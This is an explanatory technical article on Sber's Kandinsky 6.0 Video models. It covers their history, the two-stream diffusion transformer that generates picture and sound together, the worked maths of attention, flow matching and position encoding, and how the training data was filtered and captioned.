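# Kandinsky 6.0 Video: How Sber's Model Generates Video with Sound, How to Run It and How to Judge It

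## What Sber released, and the ideas needed to understand it

Kandinsky 6.0 Video is a pair of AI models that generate video clips with sound. The Russian bank Sber released both on 6 October 2026. Either model works from a written description, with or without a still image to use as the first frame. It produces a clip of up to five seconds with speech, sound effects and music, and the speaker's lips move with the words. The smaller model, Lite, has 3 billion parameters and the larger, Pro, has 29 billion. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a neural network that are set during training. Their count is a rough guide to how much a model can do and how much computing it needs.

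The developers' technical report, *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), gives the fullest account of the models, and its test results come from the developers themselves. The sound is sampled at 44 kHz, or about 44,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, which is enough to cover the range of human hearing. The generator produces video in standard definition, 864 by 480 pixels for a landscape clip, and a separate upscaling model then enlarges it to Full HD, 1920 by 1080. The finest texture in a Full HD clip therefore comes from the upscaler, which adds plausible detail.

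Users of GigaChat, Sber's AI assistant, can make clips with the models for free, according to *Пользователи «ГигаЧата» теперь могут создавать видео со звуком* (2026), a launch-day article in the Russian technology outlet CNews. Developers can download the code and weights under the MIT licence, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. Anton Frolov, the senior vice president who runs generative AI at Sberbank, told CNews that anyone may build services on the model.

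Sber is the brand name of Sberbank, a state-controlled financial group. Its team for image and video models is called Kandinsky Lab in the technical report and Sberbank's Kandinsky team in CNews' *Разработчикам открыли новые инструменты для создания нейросетей с генерацией видео и звука* (2026). The models are named after the painter Wassily Kandinsky. The first, from June 2022, generated still images of 256 by 256 pixels.

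### The video line up to 6.0

Sber's video models grew out of its earlier image models. Most of the table below follows the history of the model family in *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), the technical report on the previous generation.

| Version | Date | Clip length | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky Video 1.0 | November 2023 | 8 seconds | Video from text: first a set of key frames, then the frames between them |
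| Kandinsky Video 1.1 | May 2024 | 5.5 seconds | A first frame from the image model Kandinsky 3.0; 4.6 million training clips in place of 220,000 |
| Kandinsky 4.0 | December 2024 | 12 seconds | The family's first diffusion transformer; a separate model that adds sound to a video |
| Kandinsky 5.0 | November 2025 | 10 seconds | Flow matching; Lite and Pro video models with 2 and 19 billion parameters |
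| Kandinsky 6.0 Video | October 2026 | 5 seconds | Sound and picture generated together |

Sources differ slightly on version 1.1. *From concept to video in minutes*, a www1.ru news item on its launch, gives a maximum video length of six seconds. It also mentions controls for the shape of the frame and the amount of motion, which the table leaves out. It credits the model to Sber AI working with scientists from AIRI, a Russian artificial intelligence institute.

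The maximum clip length has halved since Kandinsky 5.0, from ten seconds to five. Native resolution has also fallen, since 5.0 could generate frames of up to 1024 pixels without an upscaler. This is partly because Kandinsky Lab built the new models from an earlier, standard-definition stage of the 5.0 training rather than from the finished ten-second model. The developers list the five-second limit and the low native resolution among the model's limitations, and Sber has promised longer clips. Kandinsky 6.5, a separate release and a newer generation, followed on 26 November 2026, as CNews' *«Сбер» представил новое поколение моделей Kandinsky 6.5 для создания изображений и видео* (2026) reported.

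### Is it the first Russian model of its kind?

Sber's announcement called Kandinsky the first Russian neural network able to create video with synchronized sound. Coverage in CNews and VSE42.RU adds little support for this claim because both outlets rely on Sber's word. CNews credits its text to representatives of Sberbank, and VSE42.RU's *Пользователи ГигаЧата теперь могут создавать видео со звуком* (2026) has nearly the same text under a notice that identifies it as Sberbank's advertising.

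The evidence hardest to reconcile with the claim comes from Sber itself. On 13 December 2024, according to the project page *Kandinsky 4.0* (2024), the Kandinsky team released two open models. One generated video from text, and the other, Kandinsky 4.0 V2A ("video to audio"), generated sound for a video. In V2A, an encoder turned the frames and a short text prompt into numbers. A network adapted from Riffusion, a music generator, then produced a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment, and a standard algorithm converted it into a sound wave. The team had altered Riffusion's design to synchronize the audio better with the video. So by the end of 2024, anyone could use two Russian models in sequence to make a clip with sound meant to fit the picture.

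Such a chain could not generate video and sound together. The sample code in ai-forever's *Kandinsky-4-v2a*, the page where the team distributed the sound model, starts by loading a finished video file, so the picture was already fixed when the sound model began. The sample also lists "saying" among the things the sound should avoid, along with hissing noise and poor quality, which suggests that the tool was not meant for speech. Kandinsky 6.0 Video generates video and sound, including speech, in a single process.

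Among other Russian developers, Yandex is the obvious candidate for an earlier example. Its YandexART (Vi) made clips of up to five seconds in September 2024, but www1.ru's *Will Help with Running* (2024) described its advance as one in movement, such as a running dog or a falling leaf. Yandex's app *Shedevrum* generates video and also lets users assemble clips from fragments and templates, which is editing. Alice AI ART 2.0, which Yandex's engineers had developed by July 2026, generates and edits images, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» начал разрабатывать единую модель для генерации и редактирования изображений* (2026). None of these appears to generate video and sound together. No earlier example from a smaller Russian developer has come to light, though one could easily have gone unnoticed.

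The claim is therefore probably right if "create video with synchronized sound" means one model generating both at once, but wrong if it includes any Russian system that adds matching sound to generated video. Even on the first reading, it is a first only for Russia. *MOVA* (2026), a paper on another model of this type, notes that Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 had already demonstrated joint generation.

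### Latents, tokens and attention

Raw video is too large for a big network to process directly. A clip of 121 frames at 768 by 512 pixels lasts about five seconds at 24 frames per second. Each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the clip contains about 143 million numbers. Most are nearly redundant, because neighbouring pixels and successive frames resemble each other.

An autoencoder removes much of this redundancy. It consists of an encoder, which compresses the video into a smaller block of numbers called the latent, and a decoder, which reconstructs the video from it. The two networks are trained together to make the reconstruction resemble the original. The common abbreviation VAE stands for variational autoencoder, the usual type. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* gives the full dimensions of K-VAE, the autoencoder that Kandinsky's upscaler uses. K-VAE shrinks height and width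 16 times each. In time, it keeps the first frame by itself and merges the remaining 120 in groups of four, which makes 31 latent frames. Each latent frame is a grid of 48 by 32 cells with 64 numbers in every cell. The total is about 3 million numbers, roughly 47 times fewer than the video's pixel values. The main generator uses a different autoencoder for the picture and a third one for sound, but the principle is the same. All generation happens in latents, which the decoders turn into pixels and sound waves only at the end.

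A transformer, the type of network behind most current language and video models, processes its input as a list of small pieces called tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of one. In the upscaler, it is one cell of the latent grid, so the clip above becomes 48 × 32 × 31 = 47,616 tokens. Each token contains little information on its own. For example, a cell showing part of a hammer head doesn't show where the nail is or whether the hammer was rising or falling a moment before.

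Attention supplies that context. For every token the network computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, gets a score for each, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of token i = e^(score i) / (sum of e^(score j) over all tokens j)

The token then receives the weighted average of the values. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values are 10, 5 and 0, the result is about 7.9, mostly from the token that matched best. A real network does this with long lists of numbers, many times in parallel, in dozens of successive layers. Training determines which queries match which keys.

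In self-attention, each token uses information from other tokens in its own stream, such as picture or sound. In cross-attention, it uses information from another stream. A text description influences the picture through cross-attention, and sound and picture can influence each other in the same way.

The drawback is that attention takes a lot of computation. If every token attends to every other, 47,616 tokens make about 2.3 billion pairs, and doubling a clip's length quadruples that number. For long or high-resolution video, Kandinsky 5.0 introduced NABLA, a method that estimates which blocks of tokens matter to each other and skips the rest. The team reported that skipping 90 percent of the pairs made training and generation 2.7 times as fast at the same quality.

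### Generating a clip from noise

A transformer that can process latents also needs a way to produce new ones. The most common approach is to start from random numbers and turn them into a clip over a series of steps. Models that do this are called diffusion models, and those built on a transformer are called diffusion transformers. Flow matching is a newer way to train them, which the Kandinsky family adopted with version 5.0.

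Training begins with a real clip. Call its latent x_0, and take a block of random noise of the same size. A number t between 0 and 1 sets how much of each goes into a mixture:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·noise

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean clip and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the text description. Its task is to predict the direction from the clip towards the noise:

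target = noise − x_0

The training loss is the average squared difference between prediction and target, which is standard for flow matching. Kandinsky Lab's report states that the main model uses flow matching with a squared-error loss, but it gives the formula only for the upscaler, where a noisy version of the low-quality video replaces pure noise.

As an example of a training step, suppose one number in the latent has a clean value of 2, the noise is −1, and t is 0.8. The mixture is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4, and the target is −1 − 2 = −3. If the network outputs −2.8, the squared error is 0.04, and training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

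Generating a clip reverses this process, starting from noise and subtracting a little of the predicted direction at each step. From t = 0.8 to t = 0.6, the step size is 0.2. With a perfect prediction of −3, the new value is −0.4 − 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2, which matches the formula at t = 0.6. With the prediction of −2.8, the new value is 0.16, which is slightly off, and the next prediction starts from that value.

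Generation takes several steps because the network can't predict the direction perfectly at the start. With a perfect prediction, one large step would be enough: from −0.4, a step of 0.8 lands on 2, the clean value. But pure noise could lead to many different clean values. Suppose the data contain only two, 2 and −2, equally common, and generation starts from pure noise at −1. The right direction is −3 if the answer is 2, and +1 if it is −2. A well-trained network predicts the average of the two, −1, because that minimizes the squared error. One full step then leads to −1 − (−1) = 0, which is neither of the real values. In a video, such an average looks like blur. Half a step leads to −0.5 instead, and a half-noised value of −0.5 is much more likely to have come from −2 than from 2. The next prediction therefore points more toward −2, and the process settles on one of the real values.

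Each prediction takes one pass through the whole network, called a function evaluation, and the number of evaluations largely determines how much time and compute a clip takes. The network uses the text description in every evaluation. Because it was trained on captioned clips, a caption about a hammer and a nail shifts the predicted directions towards latents that decode into video of a hammer and a nail.

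### Sound after the picture, or with it

A developer can generate video with sound in two ways. In sequential generation, one model turns noise into a finished clip, then a second model generates the sound from noise, using the clip as input. The reverse order, sound first, also exists. In joint generation, video and sound both start as noise and are refined over the same series of steps, while cross-attention lets the unfinished state of each influence the other.

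A hammer striking a nail shows the difference. At 24 frames per second, a frame lasts about 42 milliseconds, and the blow is shorter than that. A sound model that works from the finished picture has to infer the moment of contact from the frames, and the contact may fall between two of them or be hidden behind the hand. Some systems use only a fraction of the frames. The sample code of Kandinsky's 2024 sound model takes 96 frames from a video of up to twelve seconds. If they are spread evenly over a twelve-second video, that is every third frame, or one every 125 milliseconds, so a blow placed one sampled frame late is heard an eighth of a second late. And if the picture model drew a hammer that stops short of the nail, the sound model can't correct the picture.

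Speech is even harder. A picture model working alone decides how the mouth moves, and for how long, before any speech exists. The sound model then has to fit a particular sentence to those movements. If the sentence needs three seconds but the mouth moves for only two, the sound model must either rush the speech or let it continue after the lips stop. In joint generation, the timing of the words and the movement of the lips can both still change in the early steps, so the model can adjust each to fit the other.

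Other researchers describe the contrast similarly. *Schrodinger Audio-Visual Editor* (2025) calls the sequential design simple and modular, but finds that its errors can build up and that sound and picture can become misaligned. *MAVIN* (Liu et al., 2026) also describes the early sequential systems as weak on timing. *MOVA* attributes the problem to the fact that sound cannot influence the picture while the picture is being generated. *Efficient Audio-Visual Generation via Synchrony-Aware Cross-Modal Sparse Attention* (2026) attributes the advantage of joint models to the repeated exchange between the two streams, with no separate correction step afterwards. Most of these judgements come from people who work on joint models, and general remarks about a field are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

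Sequential systems can also overcome some of their disadvantage. The survey *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026) defines good timing as placing each sound at the frame of its visible cause, within some tolerance, and that standard applies to both designs. MMAudio, a well-known system for adding sound to existing video, has a module for synchronization, and Diff-Foley relies on a network trained beforehand to match sounds with pictures. For footage that already exists, adding sound afterwards is the only option. Joint generation is also slow. *Talker-T2AV* (2026) measured published models with parallel picture and sound networks and found that they run between a hundred and a thousand times slower than real time.

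*Beyond Co-Generation* (2026) asks whether sound and picture match in joint models because the two streams coordinate. Both streams receive the same text, so if it describes a dog that barks once and then runs off, each could place the bark early without any exchange between them. For Kandinsky 6.0 Video, there is some evidence of coordination. Kandinsky Lab cut the link between the streams in one layer after another and measured how far sound and picture drifted out of sync. In Pro, the test showed that the last ten of the 60 layers were important for synchronization.

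## How the model generates picture and sound together

A user of Kandinsky 6.0 Video writes one prompt for both picture and sound. One example in *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* has a gloved hand hammering a nail into a plank in a sunlit forest, with wood chips flying at every strike. The second half of the prompt, between two text markers, describes the sound: metallic clinks, heavy thuds and faint birdsong. Spoken words go between a different pair of markers, as in another example where a pirate captain lowers his spyglass and shouts "Land ahead!"

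Text encoders first turn the prompt into numbers. A long series of transformer blocks uses these numbers to refine the video and audio latents together. Separate decoders then turn the video latents into frames and the audio latents into a sound wave.

### Encoding the prompt

Kandinsky uses two text encoders. The main one, Qwen2.5-VL, is an open language model with 7 billion parameters that also handles images. It produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each text token. The prompt can be up to 1,024 tokens long, four times the limit in *Kandinsky 5.0*, which leaves room for dialogue and a description of the sound. The other encoder, CLIP, learned to match captions with images. It produces a single vector for the whole prompt but accepts only 77 tokens. In a longer prompt, the details past that limit reach the generator only through Qwen. These often include the description of the sound,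 which usually comes last.

The Qwen vectors pass through a refiner, a short stack of transformer blocks, before the generator uses them. Qwen processes text from left to right, so its vector for an early word contains nothing about the words that follow. In the refiner, every text token can attend to every other, including later ones. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation in the text encoder of its audio-video model, and a similar remedy.

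The network adds the CLIP vector to a vector that encodes t, the current noise level, and uses the sum to adjust the calculations in every block. The video and audio streams each have their own text module and noise-level vector, so they can draw different information from the same prompt.

### From 50 million pixels to 50,220 tokens

The video stream works with latents from the autoencoder of HunyuanVideo, an open video model from the Chinese company Tencent. According to *HunyuanVideo* (2024), this autoencoder shrinks height and width 8 times each and time 4 times, and it stores 16 numbers in every cell of the latent. It groups the frames as the upscaler's K-VAE does, so a clip of 121 frames again becomes 31 latent frames. For a landscape clip of 864 by 480 pixels, each latent frame is a grid of cells with these dimensions:

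rows = 480/8 = 60

columns = 864/8 = 108

The latent therefore has 31 × 60 × 108 = 200,880 cells and about 3.2 million numbers, compared with 150 million in the raw video. The network then groups the cells of each latent frame into squares of two by two, and each square becomes one token:

31 × 30 × 54 = 50,220 video tokens

One token covers an area of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames, or about a sixth of a second.

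For sound, Kandinsky Lab used the 44 kHz version of the autoencoder from MMAudio, a system that adds sound to existing video. The sound is converted into a spectrogram with 128 pitch bands, which the encoder compresses into about 43 latents per second, each with 40 numbers (*MMAudio*, 2024). A 121-frame clip lasts 5.04 seconds, so it has about 217 audio tokens. *SkyReels-V4* (2026), the report on another two-stream model, gives nearly the same figure of 218 tokens for five seconds of sound at this sampling rate.

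Almost all the attention computation for a clip comes from the picture, because there are about 230 video tokens for every audio token. If every video token attends to every other, they form 2.5 billion pairs, while the audio tokens form only 47,000. Attention between the two streams needs 50,220 × 217 pairs in each direction, or about 11 million, which is less than half a percent of the video stream's total.

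An autoencoder that compresses video more would reduce that computation. *KVAE-3.0* (2026) notes that newer ones, including those of HunyuanVideo-1.5 and one version of the open model Wan 2.2, shrink height and width 16 times. With the same two-by-two grouping, a Kandinsky clip would need 12,555 tokens, a quarter as many as now, and would have a sixteenth as many token pairs. HaCohen and colleagues report that one step of LTX-2 took 1.22 seconds, while one step of the larger, silent version of Wan 2.2 took 22.3 seconds on the same graphics processor. They credit much of this gap to LTX-2's compact latent space. Kandinsky Lab probably kept the older autoencoder because the video stream came from Kandinsky 5.0 and had already learned to work with that autoencoder's latents.

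### Inside one transformer block

Every block carries out the same four operations in the same order, in both streams.

1. Self-attention. Video tokens attend to other video tokens, which helps to keep the hammer the same object from frame to frame. Audio tokens attend to other audio tokens, so a strike can have a ringing tail and a voice can stay the same from one word to the next.
2. Cross-attention to the text. Each stream draws on the prompt separately. Tokens in the picture can use "gloved hand", and tokens in the sound can use "metallic clinks".
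3. Cross-attention between the streams. Video tokens attend to audio tokens, and audio tokens attend to video tokens.
4. A feed-forward layer. This small network processes each token by itself, using what the token has just received. In Pro it expands a video token from 4,096 numbers to 16,384 and then reduces it to 4,096 again.

Each of these operations computes a change, which the network adds to the existing token. For every operation, the noise-level vector sets a scale and a shift for its input, and a gate that determines how much of the change the network adds. The same block can therefore behave differently at the start of generation, when the latents are nearly pure noise, and near the end, when only fine detail is missing.

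After the last block, an output layer converts the tokens back to the shape of the latents. After the final step, the Hunyuan decoder produces the 121 frames. For the sound, the MMAudio decoder produces a spectrogram, which a network called a vocoder converts into a sound wave.

The names of the connecting layers can confuse developers who work with the code. Kandinsky Lab uses "V2A" for the layer in which video tokens supply the queries and audio tokens supply the keys and values, so information flows from sound to picture. *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (2026) calls the same operation "A2V". "V2A" is also the common abbreviation for a system that adds sound to video, such as Kandinsky's 2024 model.

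### What passes between the streams

An audio token for the moment the hammer hits the nail can draw on the video tokens that show the hammerhead. Those video tokens contain information about when contact happens, what is hitting what, how hard, and how far from the camera. The video tokens around the hammerhead can also draw on the sound. If a sharp onset is beginning to form two seconds into the audio, the predicted picture can shift toward contact at two seconds.

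With speech, more of the timing comes from the sound. When the captain shouts "Land ahead!", the tokens around his mouth need information about which vowel he is producing and for how long, because an open vowel needs an open jaw. The sound stream needs information about who is speaking and where, so that a bearded man on a windy deck doesn't sound like a child in a quiet room. HaCohen and colleagues also found that sound mainly drives the lips, while the scene determines echo and the noises of objects. Low, Wang and Katyal (2025) give a similar account in *Ovi* of their model, one of the first open models of this type.

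Some of the evidence comes from attention maps, which show where tokens in one stream draw information from the other. Low and colleagues found that audio tokens concentrated on mouths during speech and on drums during drumming. In LTX-2, attention followed a moving vehicle and shifted between speakers as they took turns. Kandinsky Lab found that audio tokens typically attended most to faces, hands and musical instruments. These maps are encouraging, but they don't establish that the finished clip depends on the information the tokens draw.

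Interventions, such as Kandinsky Lab's test of cutting the link block by block, are better evidence. The developers' settings for Lite suggest that synchronization there depends mostly on blocks 22 to 26 of 32, a little earlier in the network than in Pro. HaCohen and colleagues tried the reverse and strengthened the link. At each step they computed the prediction for one stream with and without information from the other, then exaggerated the difference:

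guided prediction = M + s_t·(M − M without text) + s_m·(M − M without the other stream)

Here M is the normal prediction, s_t is the strength of the text and s_m is the strength of the other stream. They observed that a higher s_m improved both the timing and the fit between sound and scene, which suggests that the two streams do more than follow the same prompt.

Some blocks may not need a connection. DreamX-Creator 1.0 has connecting layers only in the second half of its network, which fits the finding that the late blocks matter most in Pro. Early connections could still help with something other than timing, such as choosing a kind of sound that suits the scene.

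A known weakness of cross-attention is that its weights add up to one, so a patch of sky receives some average of the hammering even though the sound has nothing to do with it. *Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning* (2026) lists biases in background regions among the problems of two-stream models. It proposes adding learned tokens that belong to neither picture nor sound, which give attention a stable alternative to unrelated content. Kandinsky's gates can weaken the exchange between picture and sound, but they depend on the noise level and the prompt, not on whether a given patch shows sky or a hammer.

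### Why the audio stream is smaller

The video and audio streams have the same number of blocks, so each video block is paired with an audio block, but the audio stream is half as wide.

| | Lite | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Video stream | 2 billion parameters | 19 billion parameters |
| Audio stream | 0.6 billion | 5 billion |
| Connecting layers | 0.4 billion | 5 billion |
| Total | 3 billion | 29 billion |
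| Transformer blocks | 32 | 60 |
| Numbers per video token | 1,792 | 4,096 |
| Numbers per audio token | 896 | 2,048 |

Most of a transformer's weights are in tables used to compute one layer's numbers from the previous layer's. Halving both dimensions of a table leaves a quarter of the weights, which is roughly the size ratio between the two streams. In Pro, the layers that connect the streams are as large as the entire audio stream.

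HaCohen and colleagues, whose model also has a larger stream for video than for audio, justify this design on the grounds that video contains far more information than sound. Video varies in height, width and time, whereas sound in this form varies only in time. The latents of a Kandinsky clip contain 3.2 million numbers for the picture and about 8,700 for the sound, so the audio stream is large relative to the amount of data it handles.

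Keeping the audio stream small mainly saves memory. The computation in most layers grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, and the audio stream has very few tokens. Even with 19 billion parameters, it would add less than one percent to the video stream's computation, apart from some growth in the connecting layers. But the 14 billion additional weights would take up 28 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is more memory than most consumer graphics cards have.

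### Placing both streams on one clock

Attention by itself ignores order. Without further information, an audio token from the first second would match a hammer blow in the fourth second as readily as one in the first. Kandinsky, like most current models, solves this with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. Before comparing a query with a key, the network treats the numbers in each as pairs, and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query and a key would otherwise match perfectly, one pair contributes

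cos(θ × (position of query − position of key))

to the score, where θ is the speed of rotation. Suppose θ is 0.1 radians per frame. For two tokens at the same moment the contribution is 1, for tokens 10 frames apart it is 0.54, and for tokens 20 frames apart it is −0.42. Other pairs rotate at other speeds, and together they let the network distinguish small gaps from large ones.

A video token has a position in time, height and width. A quarter of the numbers that the network compares encode time, and the rest are split equally between height and width. An audio token has only a position in time. The connecting layers use the same scheme, whereas those in LTX-2 use only the time position of the video tokens.

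For the exchange to work, the two streams need a common clock. The clips that Kandinsky Lab used for training run at 23 to 25 frames per second, so it converts frame numbers to a standard rate of 24:

position = frame number / (frames per second / 24)

Frame 100 of a clip at 25 frames per second appears after four seconds. Its position is 100 / (25/24) = 96, the same as frame 96 in a clip at 24 frames per second. Ovi achieves a similar result by scaling the audio positions. Its clips have 31 latent frames and 157 audio tokens, so Low and colleagues multiply the audio positions by 31/157, or about 0.2. Without this scaling, audio token 31, about one second in, would match the final latent frame.

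Positions alone can't explain accurate lip movements, however. A latent frame in Kandinsky covers four video frames, or 167 milliseconds, and about seven audio tokens fall within that time. The position of a video token can therefore locate a hammer blow only to within a sixth of a second. More precise timing has to come from the contents of the token, where the autoencoder has stored how the picture changes over those four frames.

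### Starting from a given picture

A user can also supply an image as the first frame. The Hunyuan encoder turns the image into one latent frame, and the network places it alongside the 31 noisy ones. This adds 1,620 tokens, for a total of 51,840. The image enters only the video stream, so unless the user also describes it in the prompt, it can influence the sound only through the connecting layers.

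Three signals distinguish the given frame from the noise. The first is the frame's position in time, which RoPE encodes. The second is a mask that marks every cell of the given frame with a 1 and every cell the network should generate with a 0. Finally, the network adds one of two learned vectors to each token, depending on the token's role. Kandinsky Lab calls these vectors Token Role Embeddings.

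To find out which signals matter, the developers altered them one at a time in the trained model. When they gave the image the position of the fourth or eighth latent frame, it guided that part of the video instead of the beginning. The mask also had a strong effect. Setting it to 1 everywhere made the network treat the noise as finished picture and remove almost none of it, while a mask of 0 everywhere still produced a video, but with visible faults, mostly in the first latent frame. Switching off the role embeddings changed the results only slightly, and the developers had to amplify them many times over to see a clear effect.

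The role embeddings therefore look largely redundant, since the mask already provides the same information. They may still have helped the network learn the task, but the developers point out that only a separate training run without them could show whether they did. The experiment with positions is more interesting for users because it suggests that the model could work from a picture of a later moment, such as when the hammer lands, although Kandinsky Lab trained and released it only for first frames.

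SkyReels-V4 instead attaches the given frames to the noisy ones as additional numbers in the same cells, which adds no tokens. Changing the mask lets the same model continue an existing clip, fill the gap between a first and a last frame, or replace one region of the picture. Kandinsky's approach uses about 3 percent more tokens and offers fewer functions, but it doesn't tie the image to a fixed position on the time axis.

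### Ovi, LTX-2 and the single-stream alternative

Kandinsky Lab names Ovi and LTX-2 as models with a similar architecture. Ovi has two streams of identical shape, each with 30 blocks, and 11 billion parameters in total. Low and colleagues chose equal streams so that tokens could pass between them without converting their width, and each stream could keep the attention patterns it had learned separately. This makes the model large for the small amount of sound it generates, and they list the time per step among its limitations.

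LTX-2 has 14 billion parameters for video and 5 billion for sound, according to the main text of its report (the conclusion gives 13 and 3 billion). Kandinsky Pro is much closer to this design, with unequal streams, the same order of operations within a block and a separate text module for each stream. As in Ovi, its audio stream was trained from scratch alongside a video stream that already worked.

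Kandinsky's audio autoencoder is better than Ovi's. Ovi uses the 16 kHz version of the MMAudio autoencoder, which cannot reproduce frequencies above 8 kHz. Low and colleagues acknowledge that this can flatten music and subtle differences in tone. Kandinsky uses the 44 kHz version, which needs only 60 more tokens for a clip of the same length. LTX-2 falls between the two. It makes its latents from 16 kHz sound and uses a vocoder to raise the output to 24 kHz, although its sound is in stereo.

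The single prompt for speech and sound effects also has a precedent in Ovi. Low and colleagues first used an additional text encoder for sound-effect descriptions. The audio stream could then produce speech or effects, but it did not combine them well in one track. When they put everything into one prompt with one encoder, a standard score for the match between sound and description rose from 0.190 to 0.224, while the word error rate barely changed, from 0.033 to 0.035.

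A model can also process video and audio in a single stream. In JavisDiT++, the example in *Beyond Co-Generation*, video and audio tokens form one list and share self-attention, and only the feed-forward layers are separate. SkyReels-V4's survey of earlier work describes another such model, Apollo, and says this design couples picture and sound more tightly and lets one network learn several tasks. *JoVA* (2025) falls between these designs and those with separate streams. It keeps a video branch and an audio branch but lets video, audio and text tokens interact directly in one shared self-attention, so it needs no connecting layers.

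Shared attention over the 50,437 tokens of a Kandinsky clip would compare exactly as many pairs as the two self-attentions and two cross-attentions do together. But each token would have to divide its attention weight among 217 audio tokens and 50,220 video tokens. If all scores were equal, a video token would take less than half a percent of its information from the sound. Training can correct this by raising the scores that matter. Separate cross-attention guarantees the sound its own channel, but it causes the background problem and, in Pro, adds 5 billion parameters.

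Kandinsky Lab had tried both approaches before, but only with text and video. Kandinsky 4.0 joined text and video tokens in one list. The team switched to cross-attention in version 5.0 because joining the lists slowed training considerably, and because cross-attention worked better with methods that skip unimportant pairs when a batch contains clips of different lengths. Version 6.0 also uses cross-attention between picture and sound, which allowed the team to add an audio stream to its existing video network.

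## Preparing the data and training the two streams

The video network that Kandinsky Lab carried over from version 5.0 had never processed sound, and the new audio stream started with random weights. To work together, the two needed training on clips whose sound belongs to the picture, but such clips are much scarcer than video or sound alone. The team therefore trained each stream separately on the more plentiful material, then trained both on matched clips, and finished with a few thousand scenes that experts had selected.

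### Five datasets from one collection

*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* describes five datasets for pretraining, the first and longest phase.

| Material | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 50 million | Objects, styles and scenes |
| Video scenes | 20 million | Movement |
| Audio tracks of 5 to 20 seconds | 40 million | Speech, music and other sounds |
| Video segments with matching sound | 7 million | The link between picture and sound |
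| First frames with captions | 116,000 | Starting from a given picture |

All of this material comes from the collection behind Kandinsky 5.0, which had more than 500 million images and 250 million video scenes. The new model used about a tenth of the images and a twelfth of the scenes.

The team had already done much of the filtering. According to *Kandinsky 5.0*, its software cut the source videos into scenes of 2 to 60 seconds, then removed near-duplicates, scenes with watermarks, and scenes with too little or too much motion. It also removed scenes with a lot of text, since a model that learns from subtitled video tends to generate subtitles. For version 6.0, the developers also discarded clips with unusual frame rates, as well as clips that still contained a cut, which would teach the model that one scene can turn into another between frames.

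The audio tracks come from the same videos, but they didn't have to match anything on the screen. They total between 56,000 and 222,000 hours, while the 7 million matched segments provide only about 9,700 hours if training uses five seconds of each. That is a good reason to train the audio stream on sound in general before connecting it to the picture.

### What the reports disclose about the sources

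*Kandinsky 5.0* says the video scenes come from "various open datasets and large video platforms" but does not name them. For images, it lists LAION and COYO (two open datasets of captioned pictures from the web) and unnamed online repositories. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* refers to the same collection and adds nothing about its origin.

Neither report discusses licences for the source videos or consent from the people whose faces and voices appear in them. The reports also don't state how much of the speech is in each language. The audio stream may have learned from far more English speech than Russian, or the reverse, which could affect how well it pronounces each.

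Both reports acknowledge that the models can reproduce biases in their data. The older one gives examples from image generation, where prompts such as "teacher" or "smart person" often produced stereotyped pictures. The newer one mentions uneven representation of demographic groups, cultures and languages, but gives no figures.

### Selecting clips whose sound matches the picture

A joint model learns whatever relation between sound and picture its training clips contain. In a dubbed film, the lip movements don't match the speech. In a documentary, a narrator may talk over footage of a silent person. If many clips were like this, the model would learn that lips and speech are often unrelated, and its best prediction for the mouth would be a blurred average.

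Kandinsky Lab used two automatic measures to remove such clips. The first scores lip-sync from 0 to 5, and clips with people in them had to score at least 3. The second measures desynchronization from 0 to 1, and clips with an event that is both visible and audible, such as a hammer blow, had to score below 0.1. Clips without visible faces, about a quarter of the set, didn't need a lip-sync score. The rest show faces, which suits a model that has to generate speech.

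Both measures come from VABench, a benchmark the team later used to test the finished model. The training data therefore favoured clips that do well by its standards. Separate checks removed clips that were silent or had faint or distorted sound.

A stricter cutoff would have removed more dubbed clips but left less training data. The lip-sync test may also have removed some good clips. For example, a clip of a carpenter working silently while someone off screen explains the job could fail, even though its sound is correct. The training data may therefore include few examples of narration over a visible person. Kandinsky Lab describes the cutoffs but reports no experiment with other values or without the filter, so it is unclear how much the filter helped.

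### Captions from other AI models

There were millions of clips, so other AI models wrote the captions. For the matched segments, Google's small open model Gemma-4-E4B-it transcribed the speech, and a Qwen model described the other sounds. Another Qwen model combined these texts into one caption that also described the picture. The transcript and the sound description had the same markers that users put in their prompts.

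The transcripts need to be accurate because the network learns pronunciation from pairs of text and sound. If the pirate captain shouts "Land ahead!" and the transcript reads "Lend a hand!", training links the written words to the wrong sounds. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* gives no error rate for the transcripts.

A language model then rewrote the captions at four lengths, because not all users write detailed prompts. For the hammering scene, the longest version might describe the glove, the plank, the sunlight and each sound, while the shortest might mention only a hand hammering a nail. In pretraining, the network received the long version 70 percent of the time, the medium one 15 percent, the short one 10 percent and the shortest 5 percent. Detailed prompts are therefore closest to most of its training captions. The developers don't report how other proportions compare.

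The general image and video sets have captions in both Russian and English, whereas the video captions in the 5.0 collection were only in English. The report lists Qwen3-235B-A22B as the captioner for images and video. The standard model of that name accepts only text, so the team presumably used a version that also processes images.

### The Russian Cultural Code set

A captioner that doesn't recognize a samovar may label it a metal urn. The video model then learns what the object looks like but not its name. Kandinsky Lab addresses this with the Russian Cultural Code dataset, which covers Russian architecture, nature, faith, language and historical memory. It now has 1.2 million images and 530,000 video scenes, up from 768,555 images and 229,504 scenes in version 5.0.

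For the earlier version, annotators chose the material themselves and described it in Russian. Software translated the descriptions into English, with special handling for proper names. In training for version 6.0, the network received Russian and English captions equally often.

On the project page for *Kandinsky 5.0*, the developers said that the Lite video model understood Russian concepts better than any other open model. For version 6.0, they don't report a comparison of training with and without the cultural set, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the other data.

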